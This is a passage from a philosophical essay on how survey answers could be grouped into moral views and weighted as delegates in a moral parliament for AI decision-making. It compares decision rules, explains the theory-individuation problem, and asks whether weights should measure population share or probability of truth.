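# Grouping survey respondents into moral views for a weighted moral parliament

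## How survey answers become delegates, and why the grouping matters

A moral parliament is a procedure for making a decision when moral views conflict and nobody has settled which is right. Each view gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, with more delegates for views that have more support, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do. Philosophers designed the procedure for one person who is uncertain about ethics. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now propose using it, or simpler related procedures, for a whole population. They would survey people's moral opinions, assign delegates to the views they find, and let an AI system act on the result.

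A survey collects answers from individual people, so someone has to group those answers into moral views before assigning delegates. Catholics and Baptists could form one Christian delegation or two separate ones. People who judge acts by their consequences could sit together, or be divided by which consequences they care about. Under some decision rules, the choice of grouping can reverse the outcome even though no respondent has changed an opinion.

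### Moral uncertainty and the parliament

Suppose Alice has £20, which she could spend on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money could do, but not whether she is obliged to give it away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses this example to distinguish moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral view is right, from uncertainty about the facts. Governments face moral uncertainty too. A cabinet might agree on everything a carbon tax would do to present and future people and still not know how to weigh one group against the other.

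Alice need not treat all views as equally likely. Her credence in a view is her degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the view is correct. She might have a credence of 0.3 in a view that requires the donation and 0.7 in one that leaves her free to eat out. The difficulty is deciding what to do based on these credences.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. His blog post *Moral uncertainty* (2009) gave an early public sketch. Each view sends delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain for support on different issues before they vote. Bostrom's example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total happiness. The parliament would mostly choose selfish acts, but the utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues in return for concessions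 on the few that matter most to them. The person might end up donating part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise living selfishly.

Under simple majority voting, a bloc with 51 of 100 seats would have no reason to bargain with the other 49. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large bloc a reason to bargain with a small one, although the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, the first formal statement of the idea, call the lottery "proportional chances voting" and keep the deception. It would soon fail in a real legislature, but it causes no problem here because the delegates are imaginary. Bostrom described the parliament as a kind of metaphor that seemed to get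 things roughly right, though it was not literally correct and was somewhat under-determined.

### From a survey to a decision

The original moral parliament models one person's moral uncertainty, weighting each view by that person's credence in it. The versions for AI replace credence with population share, the fraction of people who hold a view, and this substitution needs its own defence. The AI Safety Book's *Moral Uncertainty* page, for instance, suggests that AI systems could simulate a parliament of "important moral views or stakeholders", which leaves open whether the seats belong to doctrines or to people.

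Getting from a questionnaire to a decision takes five steps:

1. Collect answers. Respondents judge dilemmas, choose between policies, or state a religion or a moral outlook.
2. Group the respondents into views.
3. Set the weights. A view's weight is the share of voting or bargaining power that its delegates have together, and the obvious candidate is the population share of the group.
4. Give each delegate preferences, as a ranking of the options or as a score for each.
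5. Apply a decision rule, which may be a vote, a negotiation or a sum.

Steps 2 and 3 produce the delegate list, which is the full set of views in the parliament and their weights. All later steps use that list unchanged.

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don't Know*, carried out the whole sequence, but used a sum instead of a negotiation. They imagined a society in which AI systems choose policies, and took their data from a choice experiment. They grouped the respondents with a latent class model, which infers groups from patterns in people's answers. The model estimates the share of the population in each class and how much the members of each class value each option. Steps 2, 3 and 4 therefore happen in one calculation, and changing the grouping changes both the weights and the preferences.

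They also explain that grouping respondents into a handful of classes is a compromise between consulting every individual and averaging everybody into a single profile. Consulting every individual's preferences might be too slow when a system has to act in a split second. Averaging is fast, but it risks losing the preferences of minorities.

Other work gives the grouping less attention. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, describe a shorter pipeline that elicits people's judgements on simulated dilemmas, infers from them what each person values, and aggregates the results. They then assume a list of ethical theories with a credence for each, because they are interested in how circumstances should shift those credences. In their running example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital has to choose between a room with scarce insulin and a room with an unconscious patient.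 At first the two theories are utilitarianism and deontology, the family of views on which certain duties and prohibitions bind whatever the consequences. In a later version they are act utilitarianism, which calculates the consequences of each act, and two-level utilitarianism, which normally follows rules and calculates only when the rules fail. Utilitarianism is therefore one theory in the first list and two in the second. This does not affect their argument, because the lists only illustrate it, but anyone with real respondents would have to choose one of the lists and would need a reason for the choice.

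### Three decision rules and one dinner

Three simpler rules for acting under moral uncertainty serve as comparisons for the parliament. They differ in how much information they need about each view. All three can use an option's choiceworthiness, or "score" for short, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a given view. An option is permissible on a view if no other available option scores higher.

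Under My Favourite Theory, the decision-maker chooses an option that the view with the highest credence permits, and the other views have no influence.

My Favourite Option instead selects the option most likely to be permissible, which is the one with the largest total credence across all the views that permit it.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness also counts how much is at stake on each view. Multiply each view's score for an option by the credence in that view, add up the products, and choose the option with the highest sum. In the notation of Martinho and colleagues, the overall score of an act *a* is

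W(a) = Σ C(t) × Wₜ(a)

where C(t) is the credence in view *t*, Wₜ(a) is the score that *t* gives to *a*, and the sum runs over all the views. Their survey version has the same form, V(a) = Σ P(t) × Vₜ(a), with P(t) the share of the population in class *t* and Vₜ(a) the value of the act to that class.

Newberry and Ord compare the rules on a case where they give different answers. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views: only human welfare matters; vertebrate welfare matters too, but clam welfare is negligible; the welfare of all animals matters; or eating pork is always wrong. Newberry and Ord specify only which dinners each view permits, so the scores below are illustrative numbers chosen to fit. Each view permits whatever scores highest in its column.

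| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 3 | −50 | −50 | −100 | −38.8 |
| Linguine with clams | 2 | 2 | −20 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Lentil curry | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie, because Human Welfare has the largest single credence. My Favourite Option selects the linguine, because Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork both permit it and their credences total 50%, compared with 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. The curry has the highest expected choiceworthiness on these scores.

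That last result is sensitive to the exact scores. If Animal Welfare gave the linguine −5 instead of −20, the linguine's expected score would rise to 0.9 and it would beat the curry. The rule needs the scores of different views to be on a common scale, and there is no widely accepted way to decide, for example, how many units of a utilitarian's lost pleasure equal one breach of a deontologist's absolute prohibition. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option don't need a common scale, but they ignore how much is at stake under each view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of someone with 49% credence that the animals of some species have moral standing, who could benefit a human being very slightly by harming those animals massively. If the remaining 51% of their credence is in a view that favours the act, both rules recommend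 it.

Kira's parliament would have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates for the four views. Sixty delegates would strongly oppose the pie, ten would strongly oppose the clams, and none would object much to the lentils. Newberry and Ord think the curry is the most plausible compromise, though they concede that the case lacks enough detail for a formal verdict.

### Sophie's two utilitarianisms

So far the list of views has been fixed, but MacAskill and colleagues show what can happen when it changes. In their example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten (option A) or refrain (option B). She has 40% credence in a non-consequentialist view, which forbids the killing, and 60% in hedonistic utilitarianism, which judges acts by the pleasure and pain they produce and requires it in this case. Under My Favourite Theory, she should choose A.

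Then Sophie learns that what she had thought was a single theory is actually two slightly different forms of hedonistic utilitarianism, and she finds them equally likely.

| | Non-consequentialism | Utilitarianism, first version | Utilitarianism, second version | Advice of My Favourite Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the distinction | 40% for B | 60% for A (one undivided theory) | – | A |
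| After the distinction | 40% for B | 30% for A | 30% for A | B |

Non-consequentialism is now Sophie's favourite theory, at 40% against 30% for each version of utilitarianism, so the advice reverses. But she has only learned to distinguish two versions of utilitarianism that both require A, and she is exactly as confident as before that A is right.

Dividing a view into variants can even make a view with far less credence win. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If the utilitarian credence divides evenly among ten variants, each has 9%, so egoism wins under My Favourite Theory. The theory may then require an act that the person is 90% sure is wrong, even when they are 90% sure that an available alternative is permissible.

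Some decision rules give different answers depending on how one divides up the moral views, and there is no agreed way to divide them. Philosophers call this the theory-individuation problem. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, proposed counting two views as one only if they can never disagree about what to do. This test divides views so finely that a person may have less than 1% credence in their favourite. Gustafsson has since given up My Favourite Theory for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded in 2022 that it can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative, according to every view the person takes seriously.

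My Favourite Option avoids the problem in Sophie's case, since 30% and 30% still add up to 60% for A. A related weakness is that its advice can depend on how one divides up the options.

Newberry and Ord think a parliament avoids this problem because its delegates can vote as individuals. But they also point out that My Favourite Theory, the rule that has the problem, is itself a kind of parliament, in which the party with the most delegates makes every decision. Few people still defend that rule, but a survey project could adopt it without using the name, simply by sorting respondents into clusters and training a system on the values of the largest cluster.

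### The same case with a thousand respondents

Sophie's numbers could come from a survey of 1,000 respondents, in which 400 reject killing one person to save ten and 600 accept it on utilitarian grounds. With these two groups on the delegate list, the utilitarians are the larger group, and a rule that follows the largest group selects A. Another question in the survey is whether an animal's pleasure counts as much as a human being's, and the utilitarians divide on it 300 to 300. If the surveyor uses that question to split them into two groups, the 400 become the largest group and the same rule selects B, even though no answers have changed and 600 people still favour A.

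When a broad view splits into narrower views that agree about the decision, the split does not change how many respondents support each option. It can affect the outcome only through a rule or bargaining process that responds to the size or number of the groups.

Grouping can change the result when the branches disagree. Suppose all 600 say that consequences determine what is right, but only 350 of them judge each act separately by its consequences and so accept the killing. The other 250 think people should follow the rules that would have the best consequences if everyone followed them, and that one of those rules forbids killing the innocent. The parliament has 100 seats, one for every ten respondents. If the surveyor keeps three groups, B wins by 65 votes to 35. If the surveyor merges the consequentialists into one view with 60 seats and gives all 60 delegates the group's majority opinion,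 A wins by 60 to 40.

Letting delegates vote as individuals does not help with this second case. Twenty-five of the 60 delegates vote for a killing that the respondents they represent reject. This happens because the surveyor had to turn 600 sets of answers into the preferences of a single view in step 4. Taking the majority opinion is only one way to do that, and the result depends on the method the surveyor chooses.

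## Decide what a delegate's weight measures

The surveyor in the last example gave the parliament one seat for every ten respondents, whereas Newberry and Ord would have allocated seats by one person's credences. The researchers who replaced credence with population share say little to defend the change.

### How credence became a headcount

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on AI systems that learn from rewards, uses "credence" as philosophers do, to mean a degree of belief.

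Martinho and colleagues openly redefine the credence of a theory as "the share of the population that adheres to that theory", which they say is equivalent to "the probability that a randomly sampled individual from the population adheres to the theory". They call their definition "congruent" with that of Kyle Bogosian, who proposed morally uncertain machines in 2017, because the shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Bogosian defines credence as an "assignment of probabilities to various moral theories of being correct".

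Szabo and Modgil treat credences as "a proxy for the relative proportions of individuals" in a group who advocate using each theory's scores. They add in a footnote that the same numbers may express one individual's confidence in the theories. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) also use credence in both senses in an earlier paper, *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, first treating it as corresponding to probability and later defining it as the extent to which a theory is "advocated by a given society".

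Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, proposes that an AI system simulate a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates "depending on how likely we think it is to be true". If people think utilitarianism has a 40% chance of being correct, it gets 40 delegates. If they give 30% each to Kantianism, which tests acts by whether everyone could follow the same rule, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character, those theories get 30 delegates each. In his example, the utilitarians might want to replace humans with digital life that uses resources more efficiently, and the Kantians would refuse. The two could compromise by keeping the humans and maximising their wellbeing.

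Hendrycks compares this with an ordinary parliament, where people elect members "in proportion to how many people have each ideology". But the number of people who hold an ideology is different from the likelihood that it is true. His proposal also doesn't specify whose judgement of likelihood sets the number of seats, because it refers only to "we".

### Holding a view and being right

A large enough poll would measure the probability that a random member of a population holds view *t*. The probability that *t* is true is how confident someone should be in *t*, and a poll is evidence for that probability only if one also assumes something about how people arrive at their moral views.

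Suppose 1,000 respondents each have a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological view. When a questionnaire asks which view they hold, all 1,000 name utilitarianism. The probability that a random respondent holds utilitarianism is then 1, although each respondent gives it only a 0.6 probability of being true. Someone can also consistently be nearly certain of a view while knowing that only 5% of people share it.

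The congruence that Martinho and colleagues point to is therefore weak. Any shares of a whole, such as market shares, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so these properties don't show that a view's population share is the probability that it is correct. Population shares would still add up to 1 if every view in the survey were false.

The two numbers would be equal if you knew that one respondent was infallible about ethics and thought each respondent equally likely to be that person. The probability that *t* is true would then be the fraction of respondents who hold *t*. Few people would accept that assumption about a real survey.

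### Counting people and weighing testimony

A survey-based weight can mean two things. On the representation reading, it measures the share of people who hold a view. Each person counts equally, however they formed their opinion, so a view held by *n* of *N* respondents gets a weight of *n*/*N*.

On the evidence reading, a delegate's weight measures how likely its view is to be correct. People's acceptance of a view counts as evidence for it, just as witnesses' reports of an accident are evidence of what happened. Their agreement supports the view only to the extent that people are more likely to hold it if it is true than if it is false.

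Probability theory shows how much these differ. The odds of a view are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a person has a 60% chance of holding the view if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Learning that one person holds it then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

A second adherent multiplies the odds by another 1.5 only if the two are independent, meaning that once we fix whether the view is true, the first person's opinion does not help us predict the second's. Ten independent adherents multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. But if ten people learned the view from one teacher and would have believed whatever that teacher taught, we learn what the teacher taught from the first person's opinion, and the other nine add nothing. If the teacher is as reliable as one independent adherent, all ten together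 multiply the odds by 1.5.

| Adherents | Independent sources | Odds multiplied by | Probability, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 4 | 5.1 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 10 | 57.7 | 0.98 |

On the representation reading, the ten adherents in each of the last three rows have the same weight. Most real people fall between the extremes. For example, someone who learned a moral view at school and later thought hard about whether to keep it is a partly independent witness.

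Population share is not even a rough approximation to the evidence reading. Suppose 600 respondents hold one view and 400 hold its only rival, so that population share divides the weight 60–40. If all the respondents are independent, each supporter of the first view multiplies its odds by 1.5 and each opponent divides them by 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁵, and the minority gets almost no weight in the parliament. If each side instead took its view from a single source, the two sources would cancel out and the survey would leave the odds unchanged.

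### What each reading requires of the grouping

On both readings, a view's weight must equal the sum of its branches' weights, as long as each adherent belongs to exactly one branch and no two branches can both be true. On the representation reading, if 350 respondents hold one branch of consequentialism and 250 hold the other, 600 hold consequentialism. On the evidence reading, weights are probabilities, and a view is true if one of its branches is, so its probability is the sum of theirs.

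Some natural ways of setting weights break this rule. Under the evidence reading, a surveyor needs a starting probability for each view before looking at any answers, and might give every view on the list the same one. With consequentialism and one rival on the list, each starts at 1/2. If the survey evidence multiplies the odds of consequentialism by 1.5, its probability becomes 0.60. But if the surveyor lists two versions of consequentialism and the same rival, each entry starts at 1/3, so consequentialism as a whole starts at 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. The same evidence raises the odds to 3 to 1 and the probability to 0.75. This is the theory-individuation problem again, now in the starting probabilities. To avoid it, the surveyor has to fix the starting probability of the broad view and divide it among the branches. Under the representation reading, guaranteeing every view on the list a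 minimum number of seats causes similar trouble, because splitting a small view can gain it seats.

The evidence and representation readings treat adherents who share a source differently. Under the evidence reading, the surveyor has to discount them before grouping anyone, because if each finished group counted as one witness, splitting a group would add a witness without adding evidence. If each independent judgment multiplies a view's odds by 1.5, twelve independent adherents would multiply them by about 130, while 300 people who all repeated one source would multiply the odds of their view by only 1.5. Under the representation reading, the 300 have 25 times the weight of the twelve. Most people learned their morality from somebody, so a surveyor could not fairly apply the discount to churchgoers and exempt people who became utilitarians after reading the same book. The surveyor also cannot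 calculate the discount from a questionnaire that asks only what people believe.

The two readings also differ about views that no respondent holds. On the representation reading, such a view gets no seats. Szabo and Modgil require every listed theory to have a credence strictly between 0 and 1, so if credence stands for a proportion of people, a theory with no advocates cannot be listed. On the evidence reading it can be listed, because a view may have a nonzero probability even if nobody has thought of it or dared to hold it.

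A surveyor who favours representation still has to distinguish a view that nobody holds from one that the sample missed. If one person in 1,000 holds a view, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of including nobody who holds it. Those people have a claim to be represented, and a larger sample would include some of them.

Another difference arises when respondents are unsure. Szabo and Modgil note that people judging simulated dilemmas are "unlikely to feel confident in their ethical evaluations", since they have seldom met such cases, and may want to divide their confidence among several theories. Szabo and Modgil suggest that conversation could help people work out those credences. In their example, an AI assistant planning a holiday reminds Sally that she has preferred good-value hotels in the past, and she replies that sustainability matters more this time.

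On the representation reading, Sally has one person's worth of weight however unsure she is. The surveyor can give it all to her favourite view or divide it according to her credences. Both methods treat people equally, but they can produce very different parliaments. For the 1,000 respondents with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the first method would give utilitarians every seat, while the second would divide the seats 60–40, reflecting each respondent's doubt.

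On the evidence reading, respondents who are less sure count for less. A respondent who is evenly divided between two views has no effect on the odds, while a representation parliament would give each view half of her vote. Suppose a respondent began with even odds, and her present confidence accurately reflects evidence of her own. If she is now 60% sure of one view, her answer multiplies the odds on that view by 1.5, and if she is 90% sure, by 9. Ten independent respondents who are each 60% sure of the same view would together justify about 98% confidence in it. These figures depend on respondents' confidence being a good guide to their evidence, and in ethics there is no obvious way to check that.

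### Mixed readings in two burning buildings

Researchers who call a number both a proportion of people and a degree of confidence may adjust it in ways that suit only one of the two. In Szabo and Modgil's hospital case, for example, a robot starts with credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. The utilitarian argument for saving the insulin depends on a forecast that a military blockade will continue, which a small robot with little time cannot make reliably. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the utilitarian credence for that option by 0.1 and leave the deontological one alone, which gives 0.06 and 0.40, or 0.13 and 0.87 after rescaling.

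A majority of respondents has lost most of its influence over how the robot rates that room because the robot's computer is slow, even though no respondent has changed their mind. Distrusting an unreliable calculation makes sense, but a competent utilitarian delegate would already allow for an unreliable forecast when scoring the options, so the surveyor could leave the weights as they were.

The adjustment has a stranger effect in the later version of the case, where the theories are act utilitarianism and two-level utilitarianism. Both theories score the insulin room higher. The two-level theory has a rule that covers the patient's room and needs no forecast, so Szabo and Modgil leave the credence in its evaluation of that room unchanged and multiply all the other credences by 0.1 before rescaling.

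| | Insulin room: score | Insulin room: weight | Patient's room: score | Patient's room: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot goes to the patient, although both theories score the insulin room higher. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that appears in every subgroup reverses in the total, and they do not think it is a fault. It happens because each theory's weight changes from room to room. If each theory had the same weight in every room, the insulin room would win by one point whatever the weights were. If the weights stand for people, the outcome is hard to defend, because it goes against every delegate's preference.

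Szabo and colleagues illustrate a different problem with a robot in a burning residential building. The robot can enter an open room where one person has collapsed, or break down the door to a closed room that has a 50% chance of containing four residents. Stakeholders are 99% utilitarian and 1% deontologist. The utilitarian scores are −1 for the closed room and −2 for the open one, and the deontological scores are −10,000 and −1,000. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives totals of −100.99 for the closed room and −11.98 for the open one, so the robot enters the open room, which the 1% prefer.

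They call this fanaticism, and part of their objection is democratic, because the robot ignores a theory that nearly all its stakeholders advocate. That part assumes the representation reading. If the 1% were instead the probability that abandoning the collapsed person is a terrible wrong, the robot's choice would look more like ordinary caution about a small chance of disaster. Philosophers who work with credences, including MacAskill and colleagues, also worry about fanaticism, but they cannot object that the robot has overruled a majority.

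### Which reading to adopt

The best case for the evidence reading is that popular moral views have often been wrong. Hendrycks points out that racist, sexist and anti-gay views were much more common in the 1960s, and that an advanced AI system built then would have had objectives that reflected them. He thinks present norms probably have flaws just as deep. A 1960s parliament that allocated seats by population would have given many to prejudiced views, and perhaps none to some views that most people now accept. If the parliament's purpose is to act rightly, a view's popularity matters only as evidence of whether the view is correct.

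Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, agrees that people can be mistaken, and that studying what they already believe is not enough to work out what an AI system ought to do. But he thinks the central task is to find "fair principles for alignment that receive reflective endorsement", meaning principles that people who disagree about morality would still accept as fair after thinking them over. He rejects the idea that designers should instead look for the true moral theory and build it in. He follows John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live. Even someone who had discovered the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel warns that this could become a form of domination.

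He also applies the point to the parliamentary model. Individuals who assign probabilities to moral theories "would still need to communicate the validity of their conclusions" to people with different but reasonable credences. This is a serious objection to the evidence reading, because somebody must then choose the starting probabilities and decide how reliable each kind of witness is. On the representation reading, a developer can at least tell people who lose a vote that their opinions counted as much as anyone else's.

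Gabriel's argument supports proportional seats less than it first seems to. One of his candidates for a fair basis is human rights, which people accept for different religious and philosophical reasons. A utilitarian and a Kantian might both accept a right not to be tortured, but a survey that recorded only their theories would count them as opponents. Another candidate is the set of principles people would choose if they did not know their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Gabriel also thinks we may need to build in limits against oppressive practices that have wide support in a society. A parliament with seats for every popular view would not set those limits by itself.

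Counting people equally is also a moral commitment. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's judgements cannot replace moral reasoning and only makes it less visible. Someone still has to decide who has standing, how to elicit judgements and how to combine them. Most surveys of adults, for example, leave out children and future generations, and counting the answers cannot show whether those groups should have had seats.

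For a project whose main data come from a survey, the representation reading is still easier to defend. The evidence reading would need starting probabilities, estimates of reliability and a record of who learned from whom, and whoever supplied these could have more influence over the seats than the respondents did. Hendrycks's objection still applies, although repeating the survey as opinions change would reduce the risk of locking in one generation's mistakes. A developer who chooses representation should stop describing the weights as probabilities that the views are true, and can't reduce a church's delegation on the grounds that its members all learned from the same catechism.

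## Choose the test for when two respondents hold the same view

Two people seldom give identical answers for identical reasons, so the surveyor needs a test for when two respondents hold the same view before counting how many hold it. The surveyor could compare what they would want done in every possible case, what they want done in the case at hand, or why they want it. Another proposal is to drop moral theories and work directly with the value of each option.

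### The same verdict in every case

Under Gustafsson and Torpman's test, two theories are versions of the same theory if and only if you are certain that you will never be in a situation where they "yield different prescriptions" (Gustafsson 2022, *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*).

The test covers only situations that the decision-maker might face. Two theories that differ only about how to govern a planet of immortals count as one theory for someone who will certainly never govern one. When a parliament directs an AI system, the relevant situations are those the system might face, and there are far more of them than a person would face. A chatbot can be in conversation with hundreds of millions of people, as Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman point out in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), and no human has ever been in that position, so a disagreement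 that comes up too rarely to matter in one respondent's life could come up every day for the chatbot.

The test has the advantages that it ignores labels and traditions and never groups together two people who might want different things done. In the survey of 1,000 people, it would separate the consequentialists who accept the killing from those who reject it.

MacAskill and colleagues object with the example of Tracy, who is choosing between two ways to allocate resources. Option A produces a slightly larger total benefit than option B, but A distributes it unequally and B distributes it equally. Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which favours A, and 98% in prioritarianism, which favours B. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Tracy doesn't know how much more, so she divides her prioritarian credence among 98 versions of the view,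 with 1% in each. All 98 versions favour B, and they would disagree with one another only in some very rare cases.

For example, suppose one prioritarian adds up the square roots of people's welfare levels and another adds up the fourth roots. Both formulas give extra weight to the worse off, but the second gives them more.

| | One person at 100, one at 16 | Both at 55 | Both at 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
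| Utilitarian total | 116 | 110 | 96 |
| Sum of square roots | 14.0 | 14.8 | 13.9 |
| Sum of fourth roots | 5.16 | 5.45 | 5.26 |

Both prioritarians prefer 55 each to the unequal outcome, and the utilitarian disagrees. If equality gives each person only 48, the first prioritarian switches to the unequal outcome, but the second still prefers equality. If Tracy might one day face such a choice, the two formulas count as separate theories under Gustafsson and Torpman's test.

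Utilitarianism is then Tracy's favourite theory, with 2% of her credence against 1% for each rival. My Favourite Theory therefore implies that she should choose A, even though she is 98% sure that A is wrong.

Gustafsson thinks this case proves little. If the objection is that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, it relies on My Favourite Option, which has its own problems. Suppose someone has equal credence in three theories, which rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two theories rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Someone who follows My Favourite Option is then open to a value pump, a series of trades that leaves them with the option they started with and less money. They could pay a little for each swap, from B to A, then A to C, then C to B.

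If the objection is instead that the 98 prioritarian versions belong together, Gustafsson replies that there must be a better way of grouping theories, which My Favourite Theory could adopt. He adds that any bias against theories with an arbitrary component, such as the exact shape of the prioritarian's formula, may be deserved, because arbitrariness counts against a theory.

In earlier, unpublished work he had given a different diagnosis: the objection assumes that conscientious people never do what they are almost certain is wrong when an alternative is almost certainly right. MacAskill and colleagues reply that they reject this principle. It conflicts with maximising expected choiceworthiness, which can recommend an act that is almost certainly slightly wrong in order to avoid a small risk of doing something terrible.

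The objection is easier to make about a survey. Suppose we replace Tracy's credences with 100 people, two of them utilitarians and 98 of them prioritarians who each use a slightly different formula. If people are grouped by exact formula and the largest group decides, the two utilitarians overrule the other 98. That is objectionable whether or not the 98 share a theory, so the objection doesn't depend on finding a better way to group them. Majority voting can produce cycles, but that is a poor reason to let the two decide. On the representation reading, a prioritarian whose formula is arbitrary still counts as one person.

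### Ten questions and a thousand respondents

Ten yes-or-no questions allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets of answers. If 1,000 respondents answered at random, they would produce about 640 different sets, and only five or six people would probably share the most common one. Twenty questions allow more than a million sets, and the expected number of exactly matching pairs among the same 1,000 random respondents is below one.

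Real answers would overlap more, because people who agree about one moral question tend to agree about related ones. But Gustafsson and Torpman's test requires more than matching questionnaire answers. Two people who answer ten questions identically could disagree about an eleventh, so a surveyor who applied the test strictly could hardly ever be certain enough to merge two respondents.

Mistakes can also make people with the same opinions appear to disagree. If each respondent has a 5% chance of ticking the wrong box on any question, two people with the same opinions will match on a given question 90.5% of the time, but on all ten only about 37% of the time.

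If the parliament follows the largest group, a few respondents out of 1,000 could decide everything. Counting each respondent's vote avoids this, but it leaves the surveyor with 1,000 delegates and no groups, which makes negotiation hard to simulate and the delegate list hard to read.

### Grouping theories that share a scale

Gustafsson has also suggested a coarser grouping, which MacAskill and colleagues discuss in their book. He took the idea from the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who argues in *Rationality and Moral Risk* that the content of moral theories should determine how far we can compare and combine them. Theories that can be compared form one class. You then follow the class with the most total credence and maximise expected choiceworthiness within it.

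In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney looks for such classes among theories that share enough principles. Utilitarians who count only human pleasure and utilitarians who count all animals' pleasure are a plausible example, because both groups can measure an option in units of human pleasure.

Members of a class can disagree about what to do. Suppose that 240 of 600 utilitarians count only human pleasure and the other 360 count animals as well. One policy would give humans 10 units of pleasure, and another would give animals 12. All 600 score the first policy at 10. The 360 score the second at 12 and the 240 score it at 0, so its average is 7.2. The class therefore supports the first policy, although most of its members prefer the second. That may be reasonable, since the two policies differ by 10 units for each of the 240 and by only 2 for each of the 360, but this comparison depends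 entirely on both groups' scores being in the same unit.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that if none of Tracy's theories are comparable, each one forms its own class, and utilitarianism wins again with 2%.

Versions of prioritarianism can be hard to compare even when they are as alike as the square-root and fourth-root formulas. To put these two on one scale, the surveyor could require that a small benefit to a person at welfare level 1 has the same value on both, which means multiplying the fourth-root scores by 2. Matching the formulas at level 16 instead would make the multiplier 4, and neither formula gives a reason to choose one level over the other.

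Gustafsson himself doubts that such comparisons are possible in general. Total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of wellbeing, and average utilitarians the average. If one unit of average wellbeing is worth one unit of total wellbeing, a policy that makes each of eight billion people one unit better off scores eight billion on the first theory and one on the second. Average utilitarianism would then count for almost nothing, and he thinks any other exchange rate would be arbitrary and less plausible still.

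His eventual reason for rejecting My Favourite Theory applies however one groups the theories, as long as the rivals remain incomparable. Suppose you are evenly divided between two theories and are about to read an argument that will raise your credence in one of them to 60%, but you don't know which. You will then choose between a partisan option, worth 5 on the theory the argument favours and 1 on the other, and a compromise worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, you should take the partisan option either way. But if the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so always taking the partisan option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, compared with 4 for the compromise. The calculation is the same for the second theory, so always taking the partisan option is worse according to both.

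Similarly, if two groups took turns at having 60% support and the larger group always got its way, each group would get 5 half the time and 1 half the time. That averages 3, when a compromise would have given each group 4 every time. The loss comes from letting the largest group decide alone, so a better test for sameness would not prevent it. A parliament can reach the compromise if its delegates bargain across decisions.

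### The same verdict on the decision at hand

The surveyor could also group respondents who want the same thing done in the present decision, whatever they think about other cases. The surveyor then wouldn't have to decide whether two formulas express the same theory. Tracy's 98 versions of prioritarianism would become one group, and Sophie's two versions of utilitarianism would stay together.

However, comparing people's first choices is not enough. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, Susan is choosing among three options and thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to have no moral value or significant moral value.

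| | Chimpanzee welfare has no moral value (50%) | Chimpanzee welfare has significant value (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Permissible | Extremely wrong |
| Option B | Slightly wrong | Slightly wrong |
| Option C | Extremely wrong | Permissible |

They think Susan should choose B, because A and C each carry a 50% risk of doing something extremely wrong. If 100 respondents divided the same way, a list of first choices would show 50 people for A, 50 for C and nobody for B. Delegates would have no record of the option their groups could most easily agree on. The surveyor therefore has to compare whole rankings, and preferably how strongly people hold them. Three options allow six strict rankings, and five allow 120.

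A more serious difficulty is that the delegate list changes with every decision. Bostrom's delegates bargain across issues, so they need preferences about more than one. Suppose 100 respondents are considering limits on animal experiments and limits on embryo research, and these illustrative scores show how much each person would gain or lose if a limit passed:

| Respondents | Limits on animal experiments | Limits on embryo research |
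|---|---|---|
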